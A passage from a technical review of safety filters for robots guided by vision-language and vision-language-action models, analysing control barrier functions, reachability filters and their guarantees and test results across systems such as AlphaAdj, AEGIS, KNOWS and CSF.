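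The number of looks is also optimistic. The calculation assumes about 3 seconds per answer, but the measured average was 4.37 seconds, so only two looks fit into the 4 m. With two looks, the same formula gives a higher risk of about 7.1%, which still passes. The distances are harder to reconcile with the system, because it discards points closer than 3 m and so would ignore the second and third looks. The calculation fits better if the 4 m runs from 7 m to 3 m from the hazard, where the system uses its depth readings.

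A more serious problem is that the theorem and the grid treat missed detections differently. In the theorem, one successful look is enough to detect a hazard. In the grid, a look that misses the wet-floor sign marks the floor around it as safe, and those points stay in the count. If each look adds the same number of points, two of the three looks must succeed before the cell becomes forbidden. If each look independently has a 75% chance of success, fewer than two succeed 15.6% of the time, which is more than the certificate allows. Closer looks usually add more points to a cell, so the true failure rate depends on which look fails.

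The calculation also covers only one approach to one hazard, although the theorem refers to the whole trajectory. If the robot misses each new hazard with an independent probability of 1.6%, its chance of entering at least one passes 10% at the seventh hazard and reaches 27% by the twentieth. Cosner and colleagues limit their guarantees to a fixed number of steps because a constant risk at every step eventually makes failure almost certain. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), which uses a proof technique similar to CORE's, also bounds the risk over a fixed number of steps.

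Ravichandran and colleagues say that the simulated success rate of about 93% in unsafe tasks validates the certificate. That rate is 28 successes in 30 trials. A system with a true success rate of 85% would do at least as well about 15% of the time, so the true rate could be below the guaranteed 90%. The 30 trials also repeated only six tasks, which gives less information than 30 different hazards would. On the Spot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 violations, or 86.6%. This result does not contradict the certificate, because a system that met the 90% guarantee exactly would fail at least twice in 15 trials about 45% of the time.

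## Adjusting a filter's caution instead of its forbidden region

If CORE's VLM leaves a wet-floor sign out of its rules, the filter treats the floor around the sign as safe. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, give the VLM a smaller job. In their system, AlphaAdj, geometry alone defines the obstacles and the barrier function h. The VLM only scores how strongly the robot should yield to what its camera shows, and the score sets α in the barrier rule

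ḣ ≥ −αh

If h is the distance to an obstacle, a robot 1 m away may approach at up to 0.6 m/s when α is 0.6 per second, but only 0.1 m/s when α is 0.1 per second. A lower α also tends to make the robot pass farther from the obstacle, because the rule limits only its speed toward the obstacle and so gives it more time to move sideways.

AlphaAdj's score is continuous, unlike Brunke and colleagues' two-level caution label, and the system updates the score while the robot drives. Chen and Chandra posted the first version in March 2026 and revised it substantially in November.

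### From a camera image to alpha

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. AlphaAdj reads the probabilities of the digits instead of waiting for the model to write a full answer.

Suppose the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 40%, 5 a probability of 35% and 6 a probability of 25%. The most likely digit is 4, but the probability-weighted average is 4.85, or about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 if 9 is the highest digit. The average can therefore change with small shifts in the model's judgment, even when the most likely digit stays the same.

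A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, turns the score s into α. Such a curve has the form

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) / (1 + e^(k(s − s₀)))

A high score gives a value near α_min, and a low score gives a value near α_max. The constant s₀ is the score at the curve's midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

The steepness matters because the scores were close together. A hospital bed scored highest and a barrel lowest, with a human in between, but only 0.074 separated the highest score from the lowest. The table shows the α values that two curves would give for these scores, using an illustrative α range of 0.1 to 0.6 and s₀ = 0.5.

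| Object | Score | α with k = 10 | α with k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel | 0.479 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Human | 0.513 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Hospital bed | 0.553 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The gentle curve barely separates the human from the barrel. The steep one separates them well but also magnifies errors. If the human's score were 0.02 lower, α would rise from 0.27 to 0.39. Neither curve can correct the order of the scores, so the robot yields more to the bed than to the human. That might be reasonable if a patient is in the bed, but less so if the bed is empty.

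Averaging may be one reason the scores sit near the middle, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits gets exactly 0.5. The choice of model also matters, as the gap between scores for humans and objects was larger when Chen and Chandra gave GPT-5.6 the same job offline. Because that test was offline, it does not show whether GPT-5.6 could answer quickly enough for the control loop.

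### The cap and the stale-score rule

A low caution score could make the robot too aggressive near an obstacle. AlphaAdj therefore computes a cap on α from the robot's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and uses the lower of that cap and the VLM's α. This way, the VLM cannot make the robot less cautious than the cap requires, though it can make it more cautious.

In the March version, the cap starts from the clearance m to the nearest obstacle:

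α_dist = α_near + (α_far − α_near) × min(1, m/M)²

Here M is the clearance at which the robot counts as safely far away. The system then divides the result by 1 + v/v_max, which halves it at top speed, and keeps it between α_near and α_far. With α_near = 0.1, α_far = 0.6 and M = 2 m, a robot 1 m from an obstacle gets a cap of about 0.23 when stationary and about 0.11 at top speed.

The cap also serves as the fallback. If the latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old, AlphaAdj discards it and sets α to the cap, the most permissive value the system ever allows. Suppose the VLM detects a person and lowers α to 0.15 where the cap is 0.3. If the VLM then stops returning scores, α stays at 0.15 for 1.8 seconds and then rises to 0.3, even if the person is still there. The March version used a stricter cap for old scores, with lower values close to obstacles, but this too could exceed the α set from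 the VLM's last score.

Keeping the lower of the old α and the cap would avoid this jump, but the robot would progress slowly if the connection to the VLM failed for long. In the March tests, a robot with α fixed at its minimum never collided, but in one warehouse scene with moving obstacles it travelled 24 m without reaching its goal.

### Why a wrong score leaves h positive

Suppose that h starts positive, the obstacles stay still and the filter satisfies the barrier rule at every moment. Let A(t) be the total of α accumulated over time, that is, its integral from 0 to t. The product h·e^A changes at the rate

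e^A (ḣ + αh)

The barrier rule makes this rate zero or positive, so the product never falls below its starting value h(0). Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−A(t))

If α never exceeds some finite α_max, then A(t) is at most α_max·t, and h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−α_max·t), which is always positive. This holds however the VLM chooses α within that bound, so h stays positive even if the score is wrong, late or different in every frame.

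A bad score reduces the guaranteed margin. A robot that starts 2 m from an obstacle and is held to α = 0.1 for five seconds stays at least 1.21 m away. If a bad score sets α to 0.6 instead, the rule guarantees only 0.10 m.

Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, develop a general theory of barrier rules whose parameters change while the robot runs. They show that the change itself matters when the robot controls its acceleration, because the filter must then also keep ḣ + αh positive, and a new value of α can make this expression jump. A robot 1 m from an obstacle and approaching at 0.5 m/s satisfies the condition with α = 0.6, because −0.5 + 0.6 is positive. If a higher caution score cuts α to 0.3, the result is −0.2. The robot is still 1 m away, but it is now moving faster than the rule permits and must brake.

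The proof also assumes that the robot can always carry out an action that satisfies the rule. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) warn that when motors are limited, an aggressive parameter can make the filter unsafe or leave it with no valid action. A robot approaching an obstacle at the speed limit v = αd has to brake at αv. At 0.5 m/s, this is 0.05 m/s² with α = 0.1 and 0.3 m/s² with α = 0.6, so a robot that can brake at only 0.2 m/s² cannot follow the limit with α = 0.6.

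The March tests show that this is a practical problem. The simulated robot collided in a warehouse containing four stationary obstacles, with α fixed at 0.6. The theorem would rule out a collision if its assumptions held. The robot had two driven wheels and could not move sideways, and the system had to convert the filter's output into a forward speed and a turning rate. Chen and Chandra do not isolate the cause of the collision.

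With the cap, AlphaAdj reached the goal in all eight combinations of scene and environment, but without it the robot collided in two, including the warehouse with stationary obstacles. A fixed maximum α led to six collisions, while a fixed minimum α made the path 18.5% longer on average. Chen and Chandra ran each scenario 25 times but reported success only as a single yes or no. These results suggest that, on a robot with real limits, protection from a bad score depends on a well-chosen cap as well as on the proof.

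### Empty floor and moving people

α multiplies h, so it can affect the robot's motion only where h already describes an obstacle. A puddle on an open floor has no barrier function. If the nearest obstacle ahead is a wall 3 m beyond the puddle, even α = 0.1 lets the robot drive at 0.3 m/s towards the wall and through the water. The VLM could recognise the puddle and give it the highest possible score, and the robot would still cross it, only more slowly. AlphaAdj therefore cannot replace a system such as CORE or Santos and colleagues', which can forbid empty floor.

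AlphaAdj also produces one score for the whole image. If a person stands beside a barrel, the same α applies to both, so the robot becomes more cautious around the barrel as well.

When an obstacle such as a person moves, h can change even if the robot stands still. Parwana and Panagou's barrier condition therefore includes a term for the change in h over time. Without this term, keeping α low does not guarantee that the robot will avoid the obstacle.

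For example, suppose a person walks at 0.35 m/s towards a robot 1 m away, and the robot approaches at the highest speed the static rule allows, αd. The distance reaches zero after about 1.7 seconds with α = 0.6 and 2.5 seconds with α = 0.1. A robot that stood still would be hit after 2.9 seconds. If the filter accounted for the person's speed, its limit would be αd − 0.35, so with α = 0.1 the robot would have to back away at 0.25 m/s from the start. The lower α delays contact by only 0.8 seconds, although a robot also steering around the person may be able to use that time.

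### Clearance in the matched scenes

Chen and Chandra tested whether the VLM's score changed the robot's behaviour by building scenes with identical obstacle geometry and changing only what the obstacle was. AlphaAdj left 0.405 m more clearance for a human than for a harmless object, while the geometric baselines left the same clearance for both.

The zero is expected because those filters received the same numbers in both scenes. One baseline, Kim and colleagues' OA-CBF, adapts α while the robot moves, but sets it from the robot's state and the obstacles' positions. A geometric filter with a low fixed α could keep the robot just as far from the human, but it would also keep the robot that far from every barrel. The test therefore shows that AlphaAdj can apply its extra caution selectively.

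The extra room also helped when a person moved unexpectedly. A person stepping towards the robot at 1 m/s takes about 0.4 seconds to cover the extra 0.405 m, which gives a filter running 60 times a second about 24 more chances to react. In a cluttered scene with a moving human, every geometric baseline collided, but AlphaAdj did not. This supports leaving room in advance, but it doesn't show that AlphaAdj would avoid a person who moves faster than in the tests or keeps walking towards the robot. In one of the March tests, an obstacle approached the robot head-on at 0.35 m/s and AlphaAdj cleared it by only 11 cm.

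The VLM took 0.158 seconds on average to return a score, including communication. The filter ran separately every 0.0167 seconds, using the latest score, so it completed nine or ten control steps during an average VLM call. In March, when the VLM still wrote out a short structured answer, the average was 0.695 seconds. Chen and Chandra also ran the revised system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small outdoor wheeled robot.

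### Different caution around each object in Safe-SAGE

*Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) adjusts caution around each object separately. The robot builds a map of occupied space from laser and depth readings. An image network labels people, and a tracker keeps each label attached to the right shape when the person leaves the camera's view.

The system then builds a guidance field, which assigns an arrow to every point in free space. At an obstacle's surface, arrows point directly away from it, and their length depends on the obstacle's label. In the main comparison, the length was 1.7 for a human and 0.5 for other objects. The system fills in the remaining arrows by solving Laplace's equation, which on a grid makes each of these arrows the average of its neighbours.

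A separate calculation produces h, called a Poisson safety function. It is zero on every obstacle and positive in free space, like the height of a rubber sheet that someone has pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. If v is the arrow at the robot's position and u is the robot's velocity, the filter requires

v · u ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. A longer arrow makes the left side more negative when the robot approaches, so the permitted approach speed falls. Close to an obstacle, this has the same effect as using a smaller α for that obstacle.

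A robot standing between a person and a wall 2 m apart gives a simple example. In one dimension the arrows change evenly from 1.7 away from the person to 0.5 away from the wall, so at a distance x from the person v = 1.7 − 1.1x. Take h = x(2 − x) and γ = 1. From 20 cm away, the robot may approach the person at 0.24 m/s and the wall at 1.29 m/s. With arrows of length 1 on both sides, the limit would be 0.45 m/s in each direction. The labels thus make the filter stricter near people and looser near walls. (The full system also uses the guidance field when it computes h, which this example leaves out.)

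Yang and colleagues add arrows that run along a line around each obstacle, so that the robot tends to pass on a particular side. The arrows lie away from the surface and do not affect the condition there.

The safety proof resembles the one for AlphaAdj. At an obstacle's surface h is zero, so the rule becomes v · u ≥ 0. The arrow points toward increasing h, so h cannot fall further. A wrong label changes the arrow's length but not its direction, so mistaking a person for a chair narrows the margin without removing the barrier. Yang and colleagues prove this only for a robot with a fixed heading that sets its velocity directly. They acknowledge that the argument fails when the robot turns, because a long body occupies different space at each heading, and they suggest adding a robustness term or rescaling the turning term. Unlike the static rule, their filter also compares successive maps to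 estimate how h changes as people move.

In a test on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, a person closed off a three-sided corridor with the robot inside. The robot settled almost exactly in the middle of the remaining space when the arrows were equal, and 0.318 m from the middle, on the side away from the person, when the arrows for humans were longer.

Safe-SAGE does not use a language model. Its labels come from YOLOv11n, a small segmentation network, and Yang and colleagues chose the arrow lengths by hand. They list language-model reasoning as future work. The underlying mathematics comes from *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, 2025), which also uses no language model and assumes that each obstacle's risk level is already known. A VLM could supply those levels, and a bad answer would then affect the margins just as a wrong label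 does.

*CRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-chosen values with a continuous risk score, again without a language model in the loop. The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and combines estimates of an object's kinetic energy, the harm from a fall, its sharpness and its heat. The arrow length is 0.5 + 1.2φ, so it ranges from Safe-SAGE's value for objects to its value for humans. If the system has no usable evidence about any of the four risks, it assigns 0.25 to each, which gives φ = 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68 and an arrow length of 1.32. Missing information therefore makes this filter fairly cautious, whereas an outdated score in AlphaAdj leads to the highest α that the cap permits.

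Zheng and colleagues also tested their system with a shallow hole, a hazard that is not an obstacle. In simulation, a robot running Safe-SAGE followed its planned route into the hole. For their own system, they tilted the laser scanner 17° downwards so it could measure the bottom of the hole. The system marked the hole as a risk region, and the robot went around it.

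## Safety filters attached to generative robot policies

Most of the filters so far corrected a planner or a human operator. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is harder to constrain because it converts camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, with no explicit map of free space. Since late 2025, several groups have attached filters, without retraining, to VLA policies and to related models that generate whole-body motions for humanoid robots.

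### Why a capable policy still acts unsafely

A VLA policy learns mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which teach it to reproduce motions but not which instructions to refuse. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences using pairs of tasks that need the same motion but have different effects, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on safe demonstrations only and ran it on a real arm, with a mannequin as the baby. The policy completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching unsafe ones. For the baby tasks, the rates were 89% and 82%.

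The policy's underlying model may already contain some of the knowledge needed to refuse hazardous tasks. A separate VLM, given the image and the instruction, flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the simulated tasks but missed every hazard to property. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass the underlying model's knowledge of harm.

Policies can also do a harmless task carelessly. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored simulated runs for problems such as contact forces above 200 N or nearby objects pushed more than 5 mm. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed 96.6% of the tabletop tasks, but only 77.6% of its runs were free of such problems.

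Retraining can make a policy safer. When Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of refusal, the real arm completed only 0.4% of the unsafe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions look alike. For *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and found that diverse training made motions safer, though many tasks still failed. This training has to be repeated for each new policy, whereas a filter can be reused across policies.

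### AEGIS and the distance to one obstacle

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced AEGIS, which adds a control barrier function after the policy's output. Before the arm moves, a VLM uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. The detector Grounding DINO draws a box around the object, and depth readings from two cameras turn the box into a cloud of points. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A fixed-size ellipsoid represents the gripper.

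In simplified notation, the barrier function is

h = n · (c_g − c_o) − r_g(n) − r_o(n)

where c_g and c_o are the centres of the gripper and obstacle ellipsoids, n is a direction of length 1, and r_g(n) and r_o(n) are the ellipsoids' half-widths in that direction. For two spheres with radii of 6 and 5 cm and centres 15 cm apart, h is 4 cm if n points straight from one centre to the other. If n is 30° off, h is only 2 cm. A poor choice of n therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is, never larger. *Collision Avoidance for Ellipsoidal Rigid Bodies with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the largest value over all directions equals the true distance between the ellipsoids, so AEGIS keeps rotating n towards the best direction.

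The usual quadratic program then corrects the policy's action, with the constraint

ḣ ≥ −10h

From 1 cm away, the gripper may approach at up to 10 cm/s.

Hu and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, with 16 tasks and two obstacle placements for each, one near the target object and one in the arm's path. They ran 50 episodes per scenario, or 1,600 in all. Their baselines were unfiltered π0.5 and another VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT. Some tests let the policy control only the gripper's position, while others also let it control rotation.

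| Method | Position only: no collision | Position only: success | With rotation: no collision | With rotation: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

(Hu and colleagues print 5.7% for OpenVLA-OFT's collision-free rate with rotation, but their results for the four groups of tasks average 11.3%.)

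Success rose along with safety because an unfiltered arm often knocked an obstacle over and blocked its own target. On long tasks, however, AEGIS with rotation lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%.

The barrier calculation added 0.356 milliseconds per control step, not counting the time the VLM took to give its initial answer. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation, discarded points and parts of the arm that the barrier does not cover. They also ran AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, but published videos of the results rather than success rates.

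AEGIS certifies an estimate of a physical distance. Its theorem assumes that the VLM names the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. If the discarded points include a pan's handle, the real gap is smaller than the estimate h. The ellipsoid can also be too large, extending 3.7 cm beyond the middle of each side of a carton 10 cm wide. Even a perfect estimate would address only collisions, so AEGIS could still allow an arm to place a phone on a hot stove.

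Identifying obstacles correctly would not by itself remove most of the collisions. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with the correct obstacle supplied by the simulator, and 27.0% of episodes still had a collision. Their own filter protects the whole arm and any held object, using a Poisson safety function like the one in Safe-SAGE. It cut the collision rate to 8.8%, but the rate was 23.3% when the held object was not protected. Both systems succeeded without a collision in about half of episodes, 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the full-body filter. Some runs failed because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

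### Finding the target in the policy's attention

AEGIS fits its obstacle only once, so the barrier stays where it was if someone moves the carton. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a filter that updates the obstacles at every step. KNOWS uses the VLM to identify the object the arm is trying to reach and treats everything else as an obstacle, whereas AEGIS uses it to identify a single obstacle and ignores everything else.

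The answer comes from inside the policy. A VLA policy divides each image into patches, and components called attention heads give each patch a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next action. Park and colleagues recorded every head in π0.5 during four simulated episodes. A few heads consistently put their weight on the object the arm was about to reach, or on the place where it was about to put something down. The filter reads the best of these heads and computes for each object

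score = attention on the object / visible area of the object

with both quantities summed over recent frames. Suppose a bowl covers 6 patches and receives 30% of the attention, while a large box covers 18 patches and receives 36%. The bowl scores 5% per patch and the box 2%, so the bowl is the target. Without the division, the box would win because of its size.

If the top two scores are too close, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the target. This is safe but may stop the arm from grasping anything. It is more dangerous when the wrong object scores clearly highest, because the filter then removes the barrier from an object the arm should avoid.

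KNOWS uses the same distance formula as AEGIS, with one constraint for each obstacle:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

where γ is between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues call h a "practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate". The geometry is sound, since a positive h in any direction leaves room for a flat plane between the ellipsoids. But h is again an estimate of distance, and KNOWS updates only the position of each obstacle after the first frame, so a bottle that falls over keeps an upright ellipsoid. The constraint also leaves out the obstacle's speed, so the filter reacts to movement only after it has happened.

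Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds because the policy has already done most of the computation. This avoids calling a second large model, but KNOWS still needs a segmentation network to track the objects. The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps per second. Park and colleagues ran the policy on a separate graphics processor. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) notes that on a robot's own computer, a network that runs at every step competes with the policy for computing power.

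Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Each obstacle moved in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. They compared KNOWS with unfiltered π0.5 and with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact location at the start and never updated it. The table averages their results over the four groups of tasks. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

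| Method | Still obstacles: collision | Still: success | Still: safe success | Moving obstacles: collision | Moving: success | Moving: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed obstacle | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

KNOWS did almost as well as a fixed filter with exact information when obstacles were still, and far better when they moved. The result with moving obstacles doesn't show how much the attention contributed, because the fixed filter also lacked the object tracker. A fairer comparison would have a VLM name the target once and let the same tracker follow every object. Attention should help most in long tasks, where the target changes partway through, but in the tests with still obstacles, KNOWS had its lowest safe success rates on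 long tasks.

The reported failures include collisions with the elbow and upper arm, inaccurate ellipsoids, and objects that the tracker confuses. A filter that relies on the policy's attention may also be least reliable when the policy itself is likely to fail. In 80 long episodes, weak attention on the target early in the run was a good predictor of task failure.

### Corrections while the policy is still planning

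Both filters change an action after the policy produces it. Hu and colleagues found that this can push the arm into positions rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically. Two papers from November 2026 propose remedies. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the policy on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different paths. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the barrier as a hard limit but makes the filter prefer safe actions that lead around the obstacle.

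A filter can also correct the plan while the policy is generating it. π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them, typically over ten steps, into a short sequence of future actions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) check the predicted gripper path after each refinement and make the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier along the whole path. The policy continues from the corrected version, so it can adapt the rest of the plan.

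On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On long tasks, it succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. The comparison favours this method because it used exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match Hu and colleagues' original results, which include AEGIS's perception errors. However, those errors alone seem unlikely to explain the large gap on long tasks.

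### Contextual Safety Filtering

Contextual Safety Filtering (*CSF*; Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also acts during generation, but its barrier measures the kind of motion rather than the distance to an obstacle. It was designed for models that turn a command such as "Throw a forward punch" into a sequence of body poses for a humanoid robot, which a separate controller then makes the robot follow. The same punch can be harmless when aimed at a punching bag but harmful when aimed at a person.

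A person writes the rules in ordinary language. For each rule, the motion generator produces an example of the forbidden act, x_unsafe, and a harmless alternative, x_safe. Both are long lists of numbers in the generator's own representation. If x is the motion being generated, its margin is

m(x) = −(x − x_safe) · (x_unsafe − x_safe) / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖

The margin is zero at the safe example and falls as x moves towards the unsafe one.

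In a toy example, two numbers describe each motion, the first for how far the arm extends and the second for how high the knee rises. The safe motion is (0, 0) and the unsafe one, a punch, is (10, 0). A proposed motion of (6, 3) has a margin of −6. Knee height doesn't affect the margin because the safe and unsafe motions differ only in arm extension.

At each refinement step, CSF replaces the proposed motion x̂ with the solution of

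minimise ½‖x − ((1 − γ)x̂ + γx_safe)‖²

subject to m(x) ≥ (1 − ρ) m(x̂) for every active rule

The constant ρ sets how much of a violation the filter removes in one step, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the motion towards the safe example. With ρ = 1, the toy motion becomes (0, 3) when γ = 0 and (0, 1.5) when γ = 0.5. The program always has a solution because x_safe satisfies every rule. The deployed solver relaxes the constraints slightly, so a small part of each violation remains.

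A rule activates if the command resembles a forbidden act or if the camera detects someone the rule protects. "Punch the wall" can therefore trigger the rule against striking people when a person is in view. If the person appears after the robot has started to move, a runtime check replaces the rest of the motion with a safe continuation.

Yang and colleagues tested CSF on four motion generators with six rules, covering violence towards people, children and animals. They generated 2,688 clips, half with CSF and half without. The scene descriptions listed who was present, so this test did not include camera errors. CSF activated the intended rule in every unsafe case.

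Yang and colleagues counted a clip as dangerous if it contained sustained bursts of fast motion with a hand or foot extended. They evaluated CSF on this measure rather than on collisions or task success. CSF cut the rate of such events by 90% on three generators and by 80% on the fourth. It preserved 88 to 100% of harmless motions, though this count includes motions that moved closer to their safe example. The baselines were the unfiltered generators and a simple blend of each motion with standing still. CSF removed more danger than the blend for the same loss of harmless motion.

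One call to the filter takes 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds, but producing the examples can take much longer. The generator Kimodo makes new examples throughout the process, which increased the time to generate a four-second motion from 1.61 to 7.60 seconds. The other three generators reuse their examples after a setup of less than a second, and each motion then takes at most 19% longer to generate.

The main weakness Yang and colleagues report is that some representations barely separate safe from unsafe acts. MotionHiFlow, which generates motions in a compressed form, had to be pulled strongly towards the safe example and lost more harmless motion than the other models.

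### Why a positive margin does not imply physical safety

For AEGIS and KNOWS, forward invariance applies to an estimated distance in metres, whereas CSF certifies a position in a learned representation. By CSF's theorem, if a proposed motion satisfies the active rules, the filtered motion does too. This guarantee covers one use of the filter on one estimate of the motion, not the robot's movement through a room.

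A harmful motion can also have an acceptable margin. In the toy example, a high kick at (0, 9) has a margin of zero, so the rule against punching allows it. CSF has separate rules for several kinds of violence, but a shove or a fall onto someone may lie in a direction that no rule measures.

The margin also does not depend on where the person is, so the same punch gets the same value whether the person stands 30 cm or 3 m away. On generators that represent the body's overall path separately, CSF leaves that path unchanged, so the robot could satisfy every rule and still walk into someone. Even a correct margin may not hold for the robot's actual motion, because the generator may round or decode the filtered numbers and the robot's controller may not follow the poses exactly.

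Yang and colleagues respond to this gap mainly with design choices and tests. They measured danger from the speed and reach of the limbs, independently of the margin. They left the body's path out of the correction so that the filter has to change the punch itself rather than satisfy the rule by moving the whole figure away. For compressed representations, they developed a version that computes the margin on the decoded poses. They also tested CSF on a Unitree G1 humanoid, where it redirected punches when a person was present, allowed a punch at a pillar when nobody was there, and interrupted a strike when someone walked into view.

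These tests support the claim that the margin tracks violent motion, but they are weaker evidence that people near the robot would be safe. The danger measure would count a fast punch into empty air as dangerous but miss a slow push that knocks someone over. Yang and colleagues did not use the decoded margin in the MotionHiFlow benchmark, where it seems most needed, and they give no success rate for the robot trials.

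*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) finds directions for safe and unsafe concepts inside a VLA policy, and a language model scores how harmful each concept is. As with CSF, keeping the policy away from an unsafe direction protects people only to the extent that the direction matches physical harm. A separate distance barrier around each person could cover some hazards that the concept misses, such as a robot walking too close without moving violently.

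## Learned reachability filters that take the constraint as input

The distance barriers in AEGIS and KNOWS help little with the open bag of sweets described earlier, because the arm has to hold the bag and whether the sweets spill depends on how the arm moves. But a person can see in a photograph whether any have spilled, and Nakamura and colleagues used labels of this kind to train a safety filter directly on camera images. Later systems let the user change the constraint without retraining, by naming objects, showing an image or writing a sentence.

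### Reachability inside a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Its transition model takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state z′.

For the bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 sequences of a real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets. They labelled the images by hand and trained a classifier g(z) to be positive for safe images and negative for spills. This classifier serves as the margin function in

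V(z) = min { g(z), max over a of the expected V(z′) }

The update has the same form as the grid-based one, but it uses the latent state instead of the physical state. It averages over the predicted outcomes, whereas classical reachability takes the worst disturbance. The latent state for the bag contains 98,304 numbers, far too many for a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates V. A critic network estimates the value, and an actor network learns the safest action. Both train on the world model's predictions, so training them requires no further spills on the real table.

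Nakamura and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses on a simulated car with only three state variables, for which a grid gives the right answer. The filter learned from images agreed with the grid on 97.6% of states. From 250 starting states that were truly safe, its actor kept the car out of the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for an actor trained on the exact state.

A second simulation shows that V can signal a failure before the classifier detects it. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one 28-step recording, V became negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at the end, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, a block fell in 36% without the filter and 20% with it, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. Training had already penalized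 the unfiltered policy for toppling blocks.

The main experiment ran a deliberately bad policy on the real arm. The policy was trained on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell. With a good policy, one sweet fell in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

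The filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition model had learned only how the old ones move. The filter can therefore protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

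### Smoother corrections with a latent barrier

This filter switches from the nominal action to the actor's action at the edge of the unsafe set. That can prevent a spill and still leave the bag on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use the learned value function as a barrier instead, so that the filter can make small corrections. Their system, LatentCBF, scores each possible action with a critic Q(z, a), which estimates the value if the robot takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It picks the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies

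Q(z, a) − ε ≥ c (V(z) − ε)

where ε is a small allowance for learning errors and c is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.85, a robot whose value is 0.45 may take any action that scores at least 0.39.

This rule needs a critic that assigns different values to slightly better and slightly worse actions. A classifier is a poor starting point because its training rewards only the correct sign. Its output tends to stay at one high level for safe states and one low level for failures, with a sharp drop between them. The value function takes on the same shape, so most actions look equally good until the robot reaches a state where the value drops.

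Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two functions:

steepest slope of V ≤ steepest slope of g × max { 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

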